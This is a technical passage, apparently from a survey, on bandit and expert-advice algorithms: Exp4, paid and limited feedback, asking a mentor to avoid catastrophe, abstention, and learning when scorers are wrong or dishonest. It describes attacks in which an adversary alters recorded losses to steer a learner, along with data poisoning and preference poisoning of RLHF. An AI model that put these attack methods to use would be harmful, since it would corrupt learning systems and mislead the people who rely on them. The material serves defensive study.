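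The organisation could run Exp3 with each adviser as an arm. For 10,000 questions, the regret bound would be about 5,640, more than half of the highest possible score. This approach wastes information. When a repair succeeds, everyone who recommended it was right, but Exp3 would credit only the adviser whom the learner followed.

### Exp4

Auer and colleagues designed Exp4 for this problem. It keeps a weight for each adviser but draws an option. Adviser i gives an advice vector for question t, which is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1. The probability that the adviser assigns to option j is ξ_ij(t), and an adviser who is certain assigns 1 to a single option. Every adviser starts with weight 1. For each question, the learner does the following:

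1. Collect the advice vectors and compute the probability of choosing each option: p_j(t) = (1 − γ) × Σ_i w_i(t)ξ_ij(t)/W_t + γ/K, where W_t is the total weight of all advisers.
2. Draw one option with these probabilities and observe its score.
3. Set x̂_j(t) to the score divided by p_j(t) for the chosen option, and to 0 for all others.
4. Estimate each adviser's reward as ŷ_i(t) = Σ_j ξ_ij(t)x̂_j(t), and multiply the adviser's weight by exp(γŷ_i(t)/K).

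In an example with three advisers and γ = 0.2, A is certain of the first repair, B gives it 70%, and C is certain of the second. The learner chooses the first repair with probability 0.8 × 1.7/3 + 0.1 = 0.553. If it does and the repair works perfectly, the estimated score is 1/0.553 = 1.807. A's weight rises to exp(0.1 × 1.807) = 1.198, B's rises to 1.135 because B gets 70% of the credit, and C's stays at 1. Given the same advice again, the learner would choose the first repair with probability 0.578.

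If the advice includes that of a "uniform adviser", who gives every option the same probability, the regret against the best adviser is at most

(e − 1)γG̃max + (K ln N)/γ,

where G̃max is the best adviser's expected total. With γ tuned as for Exp3, this becomes 2.63√(TK ln N), or about 800 in the example. If the score shows which of two answers was right, the learner has full information and can use Hedge, whose bound for 100 advisers is about 308.

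The proof follows the one for Exp3, but the total weight is now a sum over advisers. The best adviser starts with 1/N of it, so ln N replaces ln K. The noise term, Σ_i q_iŷ_i², where q_i is adviser i's share of the total weight, does not add a factor of N. Only the chosen option j has an estimate above 0, so ŷ_i = ξ_ijx̂_j. Because ξ_ij is at most 1, the sum is at most x̂_j² × Σ_i q_iξ_ij. By step 1, Σ_i q_iξ_ij is at most p_j/(1 − γ), which cancels one of the two factors of 1/p_j in x̂_j². The noise therefore depends on how likely the learner was to choose the option, even if each adviser who recommended it has a tiny weight.

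The uniform adviser is needed at the end of the proof. After averaging over the learner's draws, the noise term contains the average of the K options' total rewards. In Exp3 that average can't exceed the best source's total, but here it can exceed the best adviser's total, for example if all 100 advisers keep recommending the worse repair. The uniform adviser's total equals the average, so including this adviser guarantees that G̃max is at least the average. Adding it raises the bound by about 0.1%. An organisation that tunes γ for g = T gets the tuned bound even without the uniform adviser, since the average can't exceed T.

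An adviser can be any rule that turns a question into a recommendation, and the options it recommends can themselves be reviewers. For example, one rule might send legal questions to reviewer 3 and everything else to reviewer 8. With ten reviewers, 100 such rules and 10,000 questions, the bound is about 1,785, and the comparison is with the best rule instead of the best single reviewer. If there are four subjects and the organisation includes all 10,000 ways of assigning a reviewer to each, the bound rises to about 2,520. Running a separate Exp3 for each subject gives the same bound if the questions are split evenly among the subjects, so Exp4 helps only if the organisation can narrow down the rules.

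A majority vote can be an adviser too. If five people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Exp4's guarantee is relative to the best adviser, so adding the vote raises the standard the learner has to meet.

Asking all 100 advisers every question requires a million answers instead of 10,000, which is a lot of work when the advisers are people. The learner must also keep a weight for each adviser, which is easy for 100 people but impractical for a huge set of rules, unless the set has a structure that allows a shortcut.

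### A guarantee for a single run

Like Exp3, Exp4 can have occasional bad runs because its estimates are so noisy. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, corrected this with Exp4.P. It gives advisers the kind of bonus that Exp3.P gives sources, here in proportion to Σ_j ξ_ij(t)/p_j(t). If the uniform adviser is included, the regret is at most

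6√(KT ln(N/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as ln(N/δ) is no larger than KT. For the machine repairs and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,340, or 0.23 per question.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also explain why two simpler methods fail. Both keep a list of advisers who could still be the best. One method picks at random among the options that anyone on the list recommends. Suppose that on each question a randomly chosen adviser recommends a useless repair and the other 99 recommend a perfect one. Nobody errs often enough to be dropped, yet the learner picks the useless repair half the time. The other method follows a random adviser from the list. It does well in this case, but if there is one good adviser among more than 2T useless ones, the learner will probably never follow the good one.

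### Asking only some of the advisers

Between asking one adviser and asking all of them, an organisation can ask M of the N. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, studied the case in which the outcome, once known, shows how good each piece of advice was. Their learner draws one adviser by exponential weights and follows that advice. It then asks M − 1 of the others, chosen uniformly at random, purely to find out how good they are. If q_i is the probability of following adviser i, the probability of asking them is

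q_i + (1 − q_i)(M − 1)/(N − 1),

and the learner divides the observed loss by this number. The regret is at most 2√((N/M)T ln N). If T is known, a fixed learning rate lowers the constant from 2 to √2.

Asking a second adviser also keeps the estimated losses from becoming very large. With 100 advisers and M = 2, each adviser has at least a 1 in 99 chance of being asked, so no estimated loss can exceed 99. Seldin and colleagues note that guarantees for a single run then don't need bonuses like those in Exp3.P.

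In the repair example, the learner finds out only how well the chosen repair worked. Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, solved this harder version. The learner divides the advisers into fixed groups of M, draws a group in proportion to its total weight, and then draws an option from that group's weighted advice. The bound is

√(2 × min(K, M) × (N/M) × T ln N).

The table compares the two situations for 100 advisers and 10,000 questions.

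| Advisers asked per question | Outcome scores all advice | Only the chosen option scored, 2 options | Only the chosen option scored, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,035 | 3,035 | 3,035 |
| 2 | 2,146 | 3,035 | 3,035 |
| 10 | 960 | 1,357 | 3,035 |
| 20 | 679 | 960 | 2,146 |
| 50 | 429 | 607 | 1,357 |
| 100 | 303 | 429 | 960 |

When only the chosen option gets a score, asking more advisers doesn't improve the bound until the number asked, M, exceeds the number of options, K. With ten options, ten advisers may each recommend a different one, and the score then helps evaluate only one adviser. Kale proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors.

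How many advisers to ask depends on what an answer costs. Suppose each costs c, measured in the same points as the scores, and the outcome scores all advice. The regret bound plus the cost of the answers is

√(2(N/M)T ln N) + cMT,

which is smallest at

M = (N ln N / (2c²T))^(1/3).

If the organisation loses a hundredth of a point for each answer, it should ask about six of its 100 advisers per question. The total is about 1,840, compared with 3,135 for asking one adviser and 10,300 for asking everyone. If it loses a tenth of a point per answer, one adviser is enough. One is also about right at a hundredth of a point if there are a million questions, because the organisation has more time to learn. The formula probably recommends too many advisers for an ordinary pool, since it relies on a worst-case bound. When only the chosen option gets a score, the organisation should ask either one adviser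 or clearly more than K.

### Paying to find out the score

Checking an answer may cost more than getting it. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), by Seldin and co-authors, treats a learner that chooses one option per question but sees no score for free. It may buy the score of any option, including ones it did not choose, for c each. The regret plus the total spent is at most of order

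(cK ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √(T ln K),

and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. As with switching costs, the growth rate rises from √T to T^(2/3).

This rate comes from balancing regret against spending. If the learner buys each source's score with probability r on each question, its regret is at most √(2T ln K/r) and it spends cKrT on average. For ten reviewers, 10,000 questions and a price of 0.1 points per score, the sum of these two amounts is smallest when r is about 0.049. The learner then buys about 4,900 scores for 490 points, and its regret and spending together come to at most about 1,460 points. Buying every score would cost 10,000 points. An organisation that can check only the answers it used gets the same bound from the loss version of Exp3. It checks a random 49% of those answers and divides each observed loss by both 0.49 and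 the probability of asking the source.

If the sources are stable, the learner should eventually have enough evidence to stop buying most scores. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gave a best-of-both-worlds algorithm for paid observations. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini extended the idea to sources whose expected loss depends linearly on known features of the question, in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025). Their total cost grows as T^(2/3) against an oblivious adversary, up to logarithmic factors. One of their two algorithms reduces this to order ln T if the sources are stable and one is clearly best for each type of question. But the theorems require the learner to know exactly how often each type of question occurs.

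Label-efficient prediction sets a budget instead of a price. The learner may find out the outcome of only k questions, but each outcome shows how all N advisers did. A simple approach is to request each outcome with probability k/T and run Hedge on those questions alone. On the rest, the learner follows an adviser drawn with the current weights. Because the checked questions are a fair sample, the regret over the whole run is T/k times the regret on the sample, or about

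T√(2 ln N/k).

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2005 result by Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors to prove that this scaling works for any full-information algorithm. With 100 advisers and 1,000 outcomes for 10,000 questions, the bound is about 960, the same as for asking ten advisers about every question. The two plans use similar numbers of answers, 109,000 and 100,000, but the first requires 1,000 outcomes and the second 10,000. **If checking outcomes is the hard part, it is better to ask every adviser about a random tenth of the questions than to ask a tenth of the advisers about every question.** The questions must be chosen randomly, because checking only those that look difficult would favour advisers who are good at difficult questions.

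The learner can request even fewer outcomes by adjusting how often it asks as it goes along. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 advisers, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that such a learner requested far fewer than 50,000 outcomes and had only slightly more regret than one that saw them all.

An outcome helps the learner more if it arrives before the learner acts. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers a checker who can name the best option in advance for k of the questions. For large enough k, the regret is at most 2T² ln N/k², so doubling k cuts the bound to a quarter. With N = 100 advisers, T = 10,000 questions and k = 2,000 queries, the bound is about 230, compared with about 680 if the 2,000 outcomes arrive afterwards.

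### When a mistake cannot be undone

All of these guarantees allow the number of mistakes to keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of questions, so they are inadequate when a single mistake is fatal. Suppose a learner's risk of disaster is 1/√T on each of T questions. That risk goes to zero as T grows, which counts as success by the usual standard. But for 10,000 questions the risk is 1% each time, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. A 99% chance of surviving them all would require a risk of about one in a million per question.

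Trial and error can't achieve this. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting ruin, the learner's experience doesn't show which is which. The learner needs a way to find out about an action without taking it, such as asking a mentor, a trusted source who says what they would do.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. An algorithm can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

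The 2025 work by Plaut and colleagues covers a learner that also has to earn rewards, in a world where its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it after a failure. They make the following assumptions:

- The mentor is always available, follows a fixed policy and answers before the learner acts. The mentor may be imperfect.
- The mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking it in another is worse than the mentor's own choice there by at most a constant L times the distance between the two. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, probably call for similar treatment.
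- The learner can measure how far the current situation is from earlier ones in which it asked.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if no mistake were fatal.

The learner keeps exponential weights over the policies the mentor might be following and uses them to pick a tentative action. It then looks for an earlier situation, within distance ε of the current one, in which the mentor chose that same action. If there is none, it asks the mentor and does as the mentor says. Otherwise it takes the tentative action. It also asks the mentor at random moments to update its weights.

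The learner can therefore depart from the mentor's choice only in familiar situations, where each departure does damage of at most Lε. Asking more often reduces the number of departures, and a smaller ε reduces the damage from each. With the right settings, the total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, and not just the average. The learner's regret compares its rewards with what the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the same starting point, so it counts lasting damage, as policy regret does. Both this regret and the number of requests for help grow as

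T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, the learner asks about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds. With ten dimensions, it asks about 6,600 times, and still more than half the time over a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is itself an unsolved problem.

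An organisation with unreliable sources will find the assumption of a good mentor the hardest to meet. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a learner with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless. The organisation also cannot use a bandit algorithm to find a good mentor, because it would have to try bad ones on questions where a mistake is fatal.

### Declining to answer

A learner without a mentor can still abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models this choice. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner starts with a policy that works well in one familiar situation, and the reward changes only gradually with distance from that situation. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what acting would have earned.

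Ordinary exploration methods such as UCB, which begins by trying every option once, fail badly here. If very unusual situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, a learner that always acts on the first question can have infinite expected regret from that question alone. Too much caution can also lead to high regret. Suppose every situation lies at distance T from the familiar one. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose about LT, and the learner can't tell which without trying. If the two cases are equally likely, acting even once gives an expected regret of about LT/2, while never acting gives T/2, so the regret grows in proportion to T either way.

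Liaw and Plaut therefore have their learner act only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stop acting wherever the evidence already shows harm. The region is larger for longer runs, where larger losses are acceptable. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the regret is sublinear, though the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The learner can still make mistakes of limited size, and it has no protection against an adversary who chooses the situations.

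*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* allows an adaptive adversary, but its aim is to limit the error rate. A language model answers a question only if its confidence is above a threshold, and each of 1,000 possible thresholds is an arm. The loss combines a small penalty for abstaining with a much larger one for errors, so low regret keeps the share of given answers that are wrong close to a chosen target. If the model answers incorrectly, every threshold below its confidence would have led to the same mistake, so the learner gets information about many thresholds from one piece of feedback. This removes the usual bandit factor of √K from the regret.

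For 30,000 questions, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the error rate of a model that answers nearly everything is at most about 7.5 percentage points above its target. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a target of 10%, the error rate fell to about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention. Even a learner that meets a 5% target exactly gives 500 wrong answers in 10,000, which is acceptable only if the organisation can correct them or tolerate the consequences. The overall rate can also hide a higher rate on some types of question. When the experiment mixed two sets of questions, the error rate was 5–7% on the easier set and 16–21% on the harder one.

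## Scoring answers when the truth is unknown or the scorers are dishonest

Every guarantee so far limits regret only as measured by the scores someone records. If those scores are wrong, the learner can have almost no measured regret and still choose badly.

Let x_i(t) be the true score of source i's answer to question t, and r_i(t) the score that the organisation would record for it. Let j be the source with the highest true total and c the source that the learner chooses. On each question,

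x_j − x_c = (r_j − r_c) + (x_j − r_j) + (r_c − x_c),

because the recorded scores on the right cancel out. Adding this up over all questions gives

true regret ≤ recorded regret + Σ(x_j − r_j) + Σ(r_c − x_c).

The two sums are the total amount by which the record underrates the best source and the total amount by which it overrates the chosen ones. Suppose a checker marks 2% of the best source's answers wrong when they were right, and 3% of the chosen answers right when they were wrong. Over 10,000 questions, this can add 500 points to the regret. For ten sources, the loss version of Exp3 has a bound of 679, so the bound on the true regret rises to 1,179. The added part grows in proportion to the number of questions, unlike the recorded regret.

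Errors that affect all sources equally do much less harm than errors that favour some sources over others. If a lenient checker gives every answer 0.1 points too many, the extra points cancel when regret is calculated. If a careless checker marks each answer wrongly with probability 10%, no matter who gave it, the gap between any two sources shrinks to 80% of its true size on average. The true regret is then 1.25 times the recorded regret, and the learner still finds the best source.

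Exp3's guarantee against an adversary applies to the recorded scores. It covers a rival who bribes a reviewer to answer badly, because the recorded scores fall with the true ones. If the rival bribes the person who keeps the scores, the theorem still holds for the recorded table but guarantees nothing about the answers.

### Four ways to score an answer

An organisation can mix in questions whose answers it already knows. The scores are then exact, but a source that recognises these questions can answer only them carefully. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) points out that the method doesn't suit open-ended tasks such as translating a paragraph, which has many equally good translations, and that it may fail when students grade each other's work and collude to inflate their marks.

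Waiting for the outcome works for forecasts and other answers that events eventually prove right or wrong. But the scores come late, and sometimes they come for only one of the possible answers. If a reviewer advises against a loan and the bank follows the advice, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it, so a reviewer who rejects every application would have no recorded mistakes.

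A trusted checker can examine a random sample of the answers. This works for any question the checker can judge and keeps the scores right on average, but the learner gets fewer scores.

The simplest method, which some methods for selecting human labellers use, is to compare each answer with the majority of the other sources' answers. This requires no knowledge of the truth. The majority is usually right if the sources are mostly accurate and err independently, but if they share their errors, this scoring rewards those errors.

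### What random checks cost

Suppose the checker decides at random after each answer comes in whether to examine it, and does so with probability s. As with paid observations, the learner divides each loss it sees by both s and the probability of asking the source. This keeps the estimates right on average but makes them noisier. Each source can now add as much as 1/s, instead of 1, to the noise term in the regret bound for the loss version of Exp3, and the bound becomes √(2TK ln K/s) with the best learning rate. For ten sources and 10,000 questions, examining only a tenth of the answers raises the bound from 679 to about 2,150.

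If m = sT is the expected number of checks, the bound per question is √(2K ln K/m), which doesn't depend on the number of questions. With ten sources and an expected 10,000 checks, the average regret per question is at most 0.07, whether the organisation has 10,000 questions or a million. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the best possible total regret is of order T√(K/m), so choosing what to check by tossing a coin increases regret by at most a logarithmic factor compared with any other method.

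The checker should wait until an answer has arrived before tossing the coin that decides whether to examine it, because a source that knows which answers the checker will examine can prepare for them.

A cheap score can reduce the noise without affecting the average. Let ℓ be the true loss of the chosen source's answer and g a cheap estimate of it, perhaps from an automatic grader. The learner uses g for unchecked answers and

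g + (ℓ − g)/s

for checked ones, and then divides by the probability of asking the source, as usual. On average the correction removes the grader's errors, however biased the grader is. With right-or-wrong scores, this makes the estimates less noisy only if the grader errs less often than the source does. Suppose the source is wrong on 30% of questions, the grader misjudges 5% of its answers, and the checker examines 10%. The average squared estimate, before dividing by the probability of asking the source, then falls from 3 to 0.75. If the source is wrong on only 2% of questions, the same grader makes matters worse, because assuming that every unchecked answer is right would be more accurate.

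*On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) uses a similar correction and predicts each source's loss from a sample of its earlier losses. The corrected estimates can be negative, which the proof for the loss version of Exp3 doesn't allow, and the paper uses a different rule to turn them into probabilities.

### When three of five reviewers collude

Suppose five reviewers answer each of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The organisation acts on one reviewer's answer each time and never finds out the truth, so it gives each reviewer 1 point for agreeing with the majority and 0 for disagreeing. Reviewers A and B are honest and always right. C, D and E have agreed to give the wrong answer to the same 2,000 questions, spread evenly over the run, and to answer the rest correctly.

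| Reviewers | True total | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (each) | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| C, D and E (each) | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Whenever the three lie, they are the majority, so the honest two, A and B, get 0. The organisation scores all five answers, so it can use Hedge. A and B begin with 40% of the total weight, but after 1,000 questions they have less than 2%.

Hedge guarantees a recorded regret of at most about 181. Only the 2,000 questions affect either regret, and on each one the learner adds one to its recorded regret if it follows A or B, or one to its true regret if it follows any of the other three. The two regrets add up to 2,000, so the true regret is at least about 1,819. With 100,000 questions and the same share of lies, it is at least about 19,400. The organisation therefore acts on more wrong answers when the algorithm's recorded regret is lower. Choosing a reviewer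 at random would have a true regret of only 1,200 over the 10,000 questions, because it would follow A or B 40% of the time.

The three could produce the same table honestly. They might be reviewers who learned the same mistake from the same textbook, or language models trained on much the same data. They might also be generalists who share a misconception about a hard subject, while the other two are specialists who are right.

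A modest number of trusted checks solves the problem. If the checker finds the right answer to 1,000 randomly chosen questions and Hedge learns only from those, the true regret is at most about 570 on average. With 10,000 checks for 100,000 questions, it is at most about 1,800, less than a tenth of the regret from following the majority.

### Attacks that alter the recorded scores

An attacker can also change correct scores before the learner sees them. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, studied an attacker who wants the learner to keep choosing one particular source, as a seller might want a shop's recommendation system to promote one product. The attacker sees each choice and its loss, and can change the loss to any value between 0 and 1. The attacker doesn't know the future losses or the learner's algorithm, only how fast the algorithm's regret bound grows.

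Such an attacker can provably make any learner with sublinear regret choose the target on all but a vanishing share of the questions. The total size of the attacker's changes is also sublinear, so the average change per question goes to zero.

The attack works because of the learner's own regret guarantee. If the altered record makes the target look best, a learner with low regret on that record soon settles on the target, and the attacker then has little left to alter. A learner with a better regret rate settles sooner, so the attacker needs to alter less in total.

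For Exp3, the total alteration is of order √T if the target's true loss stays clearly below the maximum, and of order T^(3/4) in the worst case, where the target always has the highest possible loss. Ma and Zhou also proved that any attack designed to work on every algorithm with Exp3's regret rate needs a total alteration of at least order √T against some of them. The total for their attack is therefore close to the smallest possible in the first case, but the exact rate for the worst case is still open.

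In the experiments with two sources, the target had a loss of 0.5 on every question and the other source had a loss of 0. Over a million questions, Exp3 chose the target 1.5% of the time without an attack and 98.5% of the time under attack. The alterations totaled about 14,500 points, or 0.0145 per question. When the target's loss was always 1, Exp3 under attack still chose it 92% of the time, with an average alteration of 0.11 per question.

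Stable sources are no safer if the learner relies on their stability. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that an attacker can then force regret proportional to T with alterations that total only order ln T. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists work on other attackers, who falsify the description of the question or replace the learner's choice with another.

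One defence is to assume a limit on the total alteration, as *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) does for stable sources. Ma and Zhou tested a robust 2020 variant of Exp3 whose regret bound grows in proportion to this limit. The variant must be given the limit in advance, and it keeps Exp3's regret rate only if the limit is at most of order √T. With the limit set at 1,000 points for a million questions, it still chose the target 98% of the time in the first experiment, because the attacker's changes totalled about 17,300 points. Raising the limit to about 250,000 reduced this to 63%, but the variant's regret bound is then far weaker than Exp3's.

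A learner with low true regret may still let an attacker promote a source that is almost as good as the best. If two sources differ by 0.01 points per question, always choosing the worse one loses 100 points over 10,000 questions, which is within the regret bound of 166 for the loss version of Exp3 with two sources. Ma and Zhou leave open how to defend against such an attacker. Random checks help if the attacker can't change the checker's results, because the learner can then ignore all other scores.

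### Learning from users when some of them lie

The people who receive the answers often also score them. For example, a marketplace may use its customers' reviews to learn which merchants to recommend, and a merchant can pay for false reviews.

Pooling all the reviews is the fastest way to learn if everyone is honest, but a small dishonest minority can change which merchant looks best. Suppose honest customers have an average loss of 0.10 with merchant A and 0.20 with merchant B. If 10% of customers always falsely report a loss of 1 for A and 0 for B, the pooled averages are 0.19 for A and 0.18 for B. An algorithm that minimises the pooled loss will recommend B, and honest customers will lose an average of 0.1 more per purchase than they would with A for as long as the lying continues.

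*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) instead evaluates the learner only on the honest users' total loss, compared with what they would have lost by always using the single source that is best for them. The learner knows which user each decision is for, but not which users are honest. Dishonest users' reports may be arbitrary and coordinated.

#### How each source learns when to take part

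Ideally, each source would take part only in decisions for honest users, so false reports could neither help nor harm it. Since nobody knows who is honest, the algorithm learns when each source should take part. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives a simple version with a short proof. It assumes full information, meaning that each user reports the losses of all the sources after every decision.

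The main learner keeps exponential weights over the sources. In addition, each pair of a source and a user has a small learner of its own, which chooses between two options, taking part and staying out. For each decision, the algorithm does the following:

1. For the current user, get from each source's small learner a number z between 0 and 1, the extent to which the source takes part.
2. Multiply each source's main weight by its z, and choose a source with probability proportional to the result.
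3. Collect the user's reported losses and compute the average loss under these probabilities.
4. Update each small learner, with the source's own loss for "taking part" and the average loss for "staying out".
5. Update the main weights. Each source's loss here is z times its own loss plus (1 − z) times the average loss.

A source that stays out is given the average loss in step 5, so the report doesn't change its main weight. If a dishonest user keeps reporting high losses for a good source, that source's small learner for this user soon learns to keep the source out. The source then loses no more weight through that user, and its participation for everyone else doesn't change.

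The proof follows the source j that is best for the honest users. Let a_t be the average loss minus j's loss on decision t, which is the amount by which j beats the learner. The learner's regret on behalf of the honest users is the sum of a_t over their decisions. The guarantee for the main weights says that no source can beat the learner by much while taking part:

Σ z_t a_t ≤ order √(T ln K).

The small learners do almost as well as any fixed plan, and one possible plan for j is to take part for the honest users and nobody else. With U users who make k decisions each, every small learner can fall short by order √k, so

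Σ_honest a_t ≤ Σ z_t a_t + order U√k.

Together, the two inequalities bound the honest users' regret by order √(T ln K) + U√k. Neither step requires knowing who is honest, so the bound holds for every group of users at once. The proof also doesn't depend on the group's members telling the truth, so the group could instead consist of people with similar tastes.

#### The extra regret per user

The simple version costs each user about √k even if everyone is honest, because every small learner starts undecided. The 2017 work improves on this by letting every source take part fully for every user at first. The algorithm then has to learn only where a source should stay out. If α is the fraction of manipulative users, the total regret is of order √(T(αU + ln K)), which comes to about

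√(k(α + (ln K)/U))

per user. The part with ln K is the cost of finding the best source, which the users share. The rest, roughly √(kα), is the extra regret due to manipulation. It depends on how many users are dishonest and not on how many reports they file.

The table gives these rates for 10,000 users who make 100 decisions each, with 100 sources and 10% manipulative users. It leaves out constants, so only the comparison between the rows is meaningful.

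| Method | Regret per user over 100 decisions |
|---|---|
| Each user learns alone | 21.5 |
| Christiano's algorithm | 3.2 |
| Christiano's algorithm with a social graph | 1.9 |
| The honest users know each other and pool their reports | 0.2 |

The extra regret per decision is about √(α/k), so it shrinks as users make more decisions. In this example, it is about 0.3 after one decision. Christiano concedes that the bound offers little protection until users have made at least a handful of decisions.

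Dishonest users can also do harm with reports that are neutral on average. Suppose a user's reports alternate between making a source look one point better than average and one point worse. The algorithm multiplies the source's weight by 1 + ε and then by 1 − ε, so each pair of reports multiplies it by 1 − ε². With ε = 0.1, a thousand pairs reduce the weight to about 0.00004 of its original value. The small learner doesn't learn to stay out, because the source does as well as the average. Christiano fixes this by adding a penalty to the loss for taking part, proportional to the square of the gap between the source's loss and the average. The penalty matters most when the honest group is small, because most of the reports then come from other people.

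#### What a social graph adds

So far, the algorithm has learned about each user separately. If it also has data on who is friends with whom, it can use the fact that honest people seldom befriend manipulators. A source that has learned to abstain for one user can then become more cautious with that user's friends.

To do this, the algorithm keeps a large table for each source, with an entry for each pair of users that works like the probability that both belong to the same group. It updates the table by semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, and favours tables in which friends belong together. The fraction α in the regret is then replaced by

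α_E + (ln d)/d,

up to a constant, where d is the number of friends per user and α_E is the share of honest users' friendships that are with manipulators. If 10% of all users are manipulative but only 1% of honest users' friends are, and everyone has 200 friends, this sum is about 0.036 instead of 0.1. Most of it comes from (ln d)/d, so in this example having more friends would help more than having fewer bad ones. Christiano suspects that the factor ln d is avoidable.

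The gain depends on manipulators being unable to befriend many honest users. Fake accounts that befriend only each other don't weaken the protection much, but α_E rises if people accept friend requests from strangers.

#### When users see only the chosen source

An organisation that asks one source per question learns only that source's loss from each user's report, which limits how much pooling the reports can help. Christiano proved that with K sources, no algorithm can guarantee much to every group of users before each user has made about K decisions. By then, each user could have learned nearly as much alone.

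In the proof, each user makes K/2 decisions. The first time a user tries a source, the result is a coin flip, and any repeat is a failure. No user can try more than half of the sources, so at least one source remains untried by half of the users or more. About half of those users would have had no loss if they had always chosen that source, but as a group they failed on about half of their decisions or more. The algorithm could not have predicted which users the source would suit, because other users' reports about it carry no information about what these users would have found.

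Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005), in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, had obtained a much better result for the same kind of feedback. In their model, a constant fraction of the users are honest, and the honest users form coalitions whose members find the same expected quality if they try the same source at the same time. Quality may change over time. The average regret per honest user falls to any chosen small constant after a number of rounds that grows only with a power of a logarithm. Christiano's counterexample violates the assumption about coalitions, since its users differ in ways that no one can predict. The assumption is reasonable for a product that works the same way for everyone, but a merchant who treats some customers worse than others would break it.

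The limit is less severe when there are few options, even if many advisers recommend them. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) considers the case of two options, where a user meets one merchant at a time and decides whether to deal with that merchant. The honest users' losses approach those of the best fixed list of merchants after a constant number of decisions per user, even if most users are malicious. In the 2017 version, the regret per user grows as k^(2/3) when the algorithm has no social graph.

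These guarantees limit the damage each manipulator can do, but someone who can open a million accounts can still do a lot of damage. Christiano suggests charging each new user an entry fee and redistributing the money to compensate for it, but leaves open how to design the payments.

### A manager who checks a few items

Steinhardt and colleagues studied a related problem in which a manager wants to select the best items from a collection, such as a set of essays. Many raters each rate some of the items, and the manager adds a small number of trusted ratings. Only a fraction h of the raters are reliable, and h may be well below one half. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

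Without those ratings, the task is impossible if fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Adversaries could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings exactly but shuffle the items, so that a different set gets the high ratings. No one could then tell from the two groups' ratings alone which group to believe.

The method works because reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a group that contains at least a fraction h of all raters. At most 1/h separate groups can be that large. If 40% of the raters are reliable, there are at most two such groups, and the manager can tell which one to trust by rating a few random items.

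Finding the groups is the difficult part, because two raters in a large collection have rated hardly any of the same items. The algorithm looks for a complete table of each rater's favourite items that fits the available ratings and contains only a few distinct patterns. It also limits every rater to the same number of favourites. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

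The reliable raters don't have to be very accurate. For items that are either good or bad, a 60% chance of each rating being right is enough. But their errors must be independent, and they must agree with the manager on which items are better.

If the manager wants to select a fraction b of the items with an average quality at most ε below that of the true best, the required numbers of ratings are, apart from logarithms, of order

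1/(bε²) for the manager and 1/(bh³ε⁴) for each rater,

when there are as many items as raters. Neither number grows with the size of the collection. The manager's share is close to the minimum possible and can be quite small. For h = 0.4, b = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, it is about 160 ratings including the logarithm, if the unspecified constant is 1. The same calculation gives about 20,000 ratings for each rater, which no one would do in practice. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this number is probably not the best possible.

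The same idea is easy to apply with only five reviewers who all answer every question. A and B always agree with each other, and so do C, D and E, so the manager only has to choose between two groups. The groups disagree on 20% of the questions, so if the manager checks 20 at random, there is about a 99% chance that they disagree on at least one of them. Checking only questions on which the groups disagree is more efficient, since the others can't show which group is better. One such check is enough here, because A and B are always right.

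The manager in this model rates items after all the other ratings are in, so the adversaries can't react to the result. But a learner that keeps asking questions gives its sources time to adapt. If it stopped checking answers after the first 20 questions, three colluding reviewers could answer honestly until then and lie afterwards, so the learner has to keep checking at random for as long as it relies on them.

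## Keeping sources truthful when they want to be chosen

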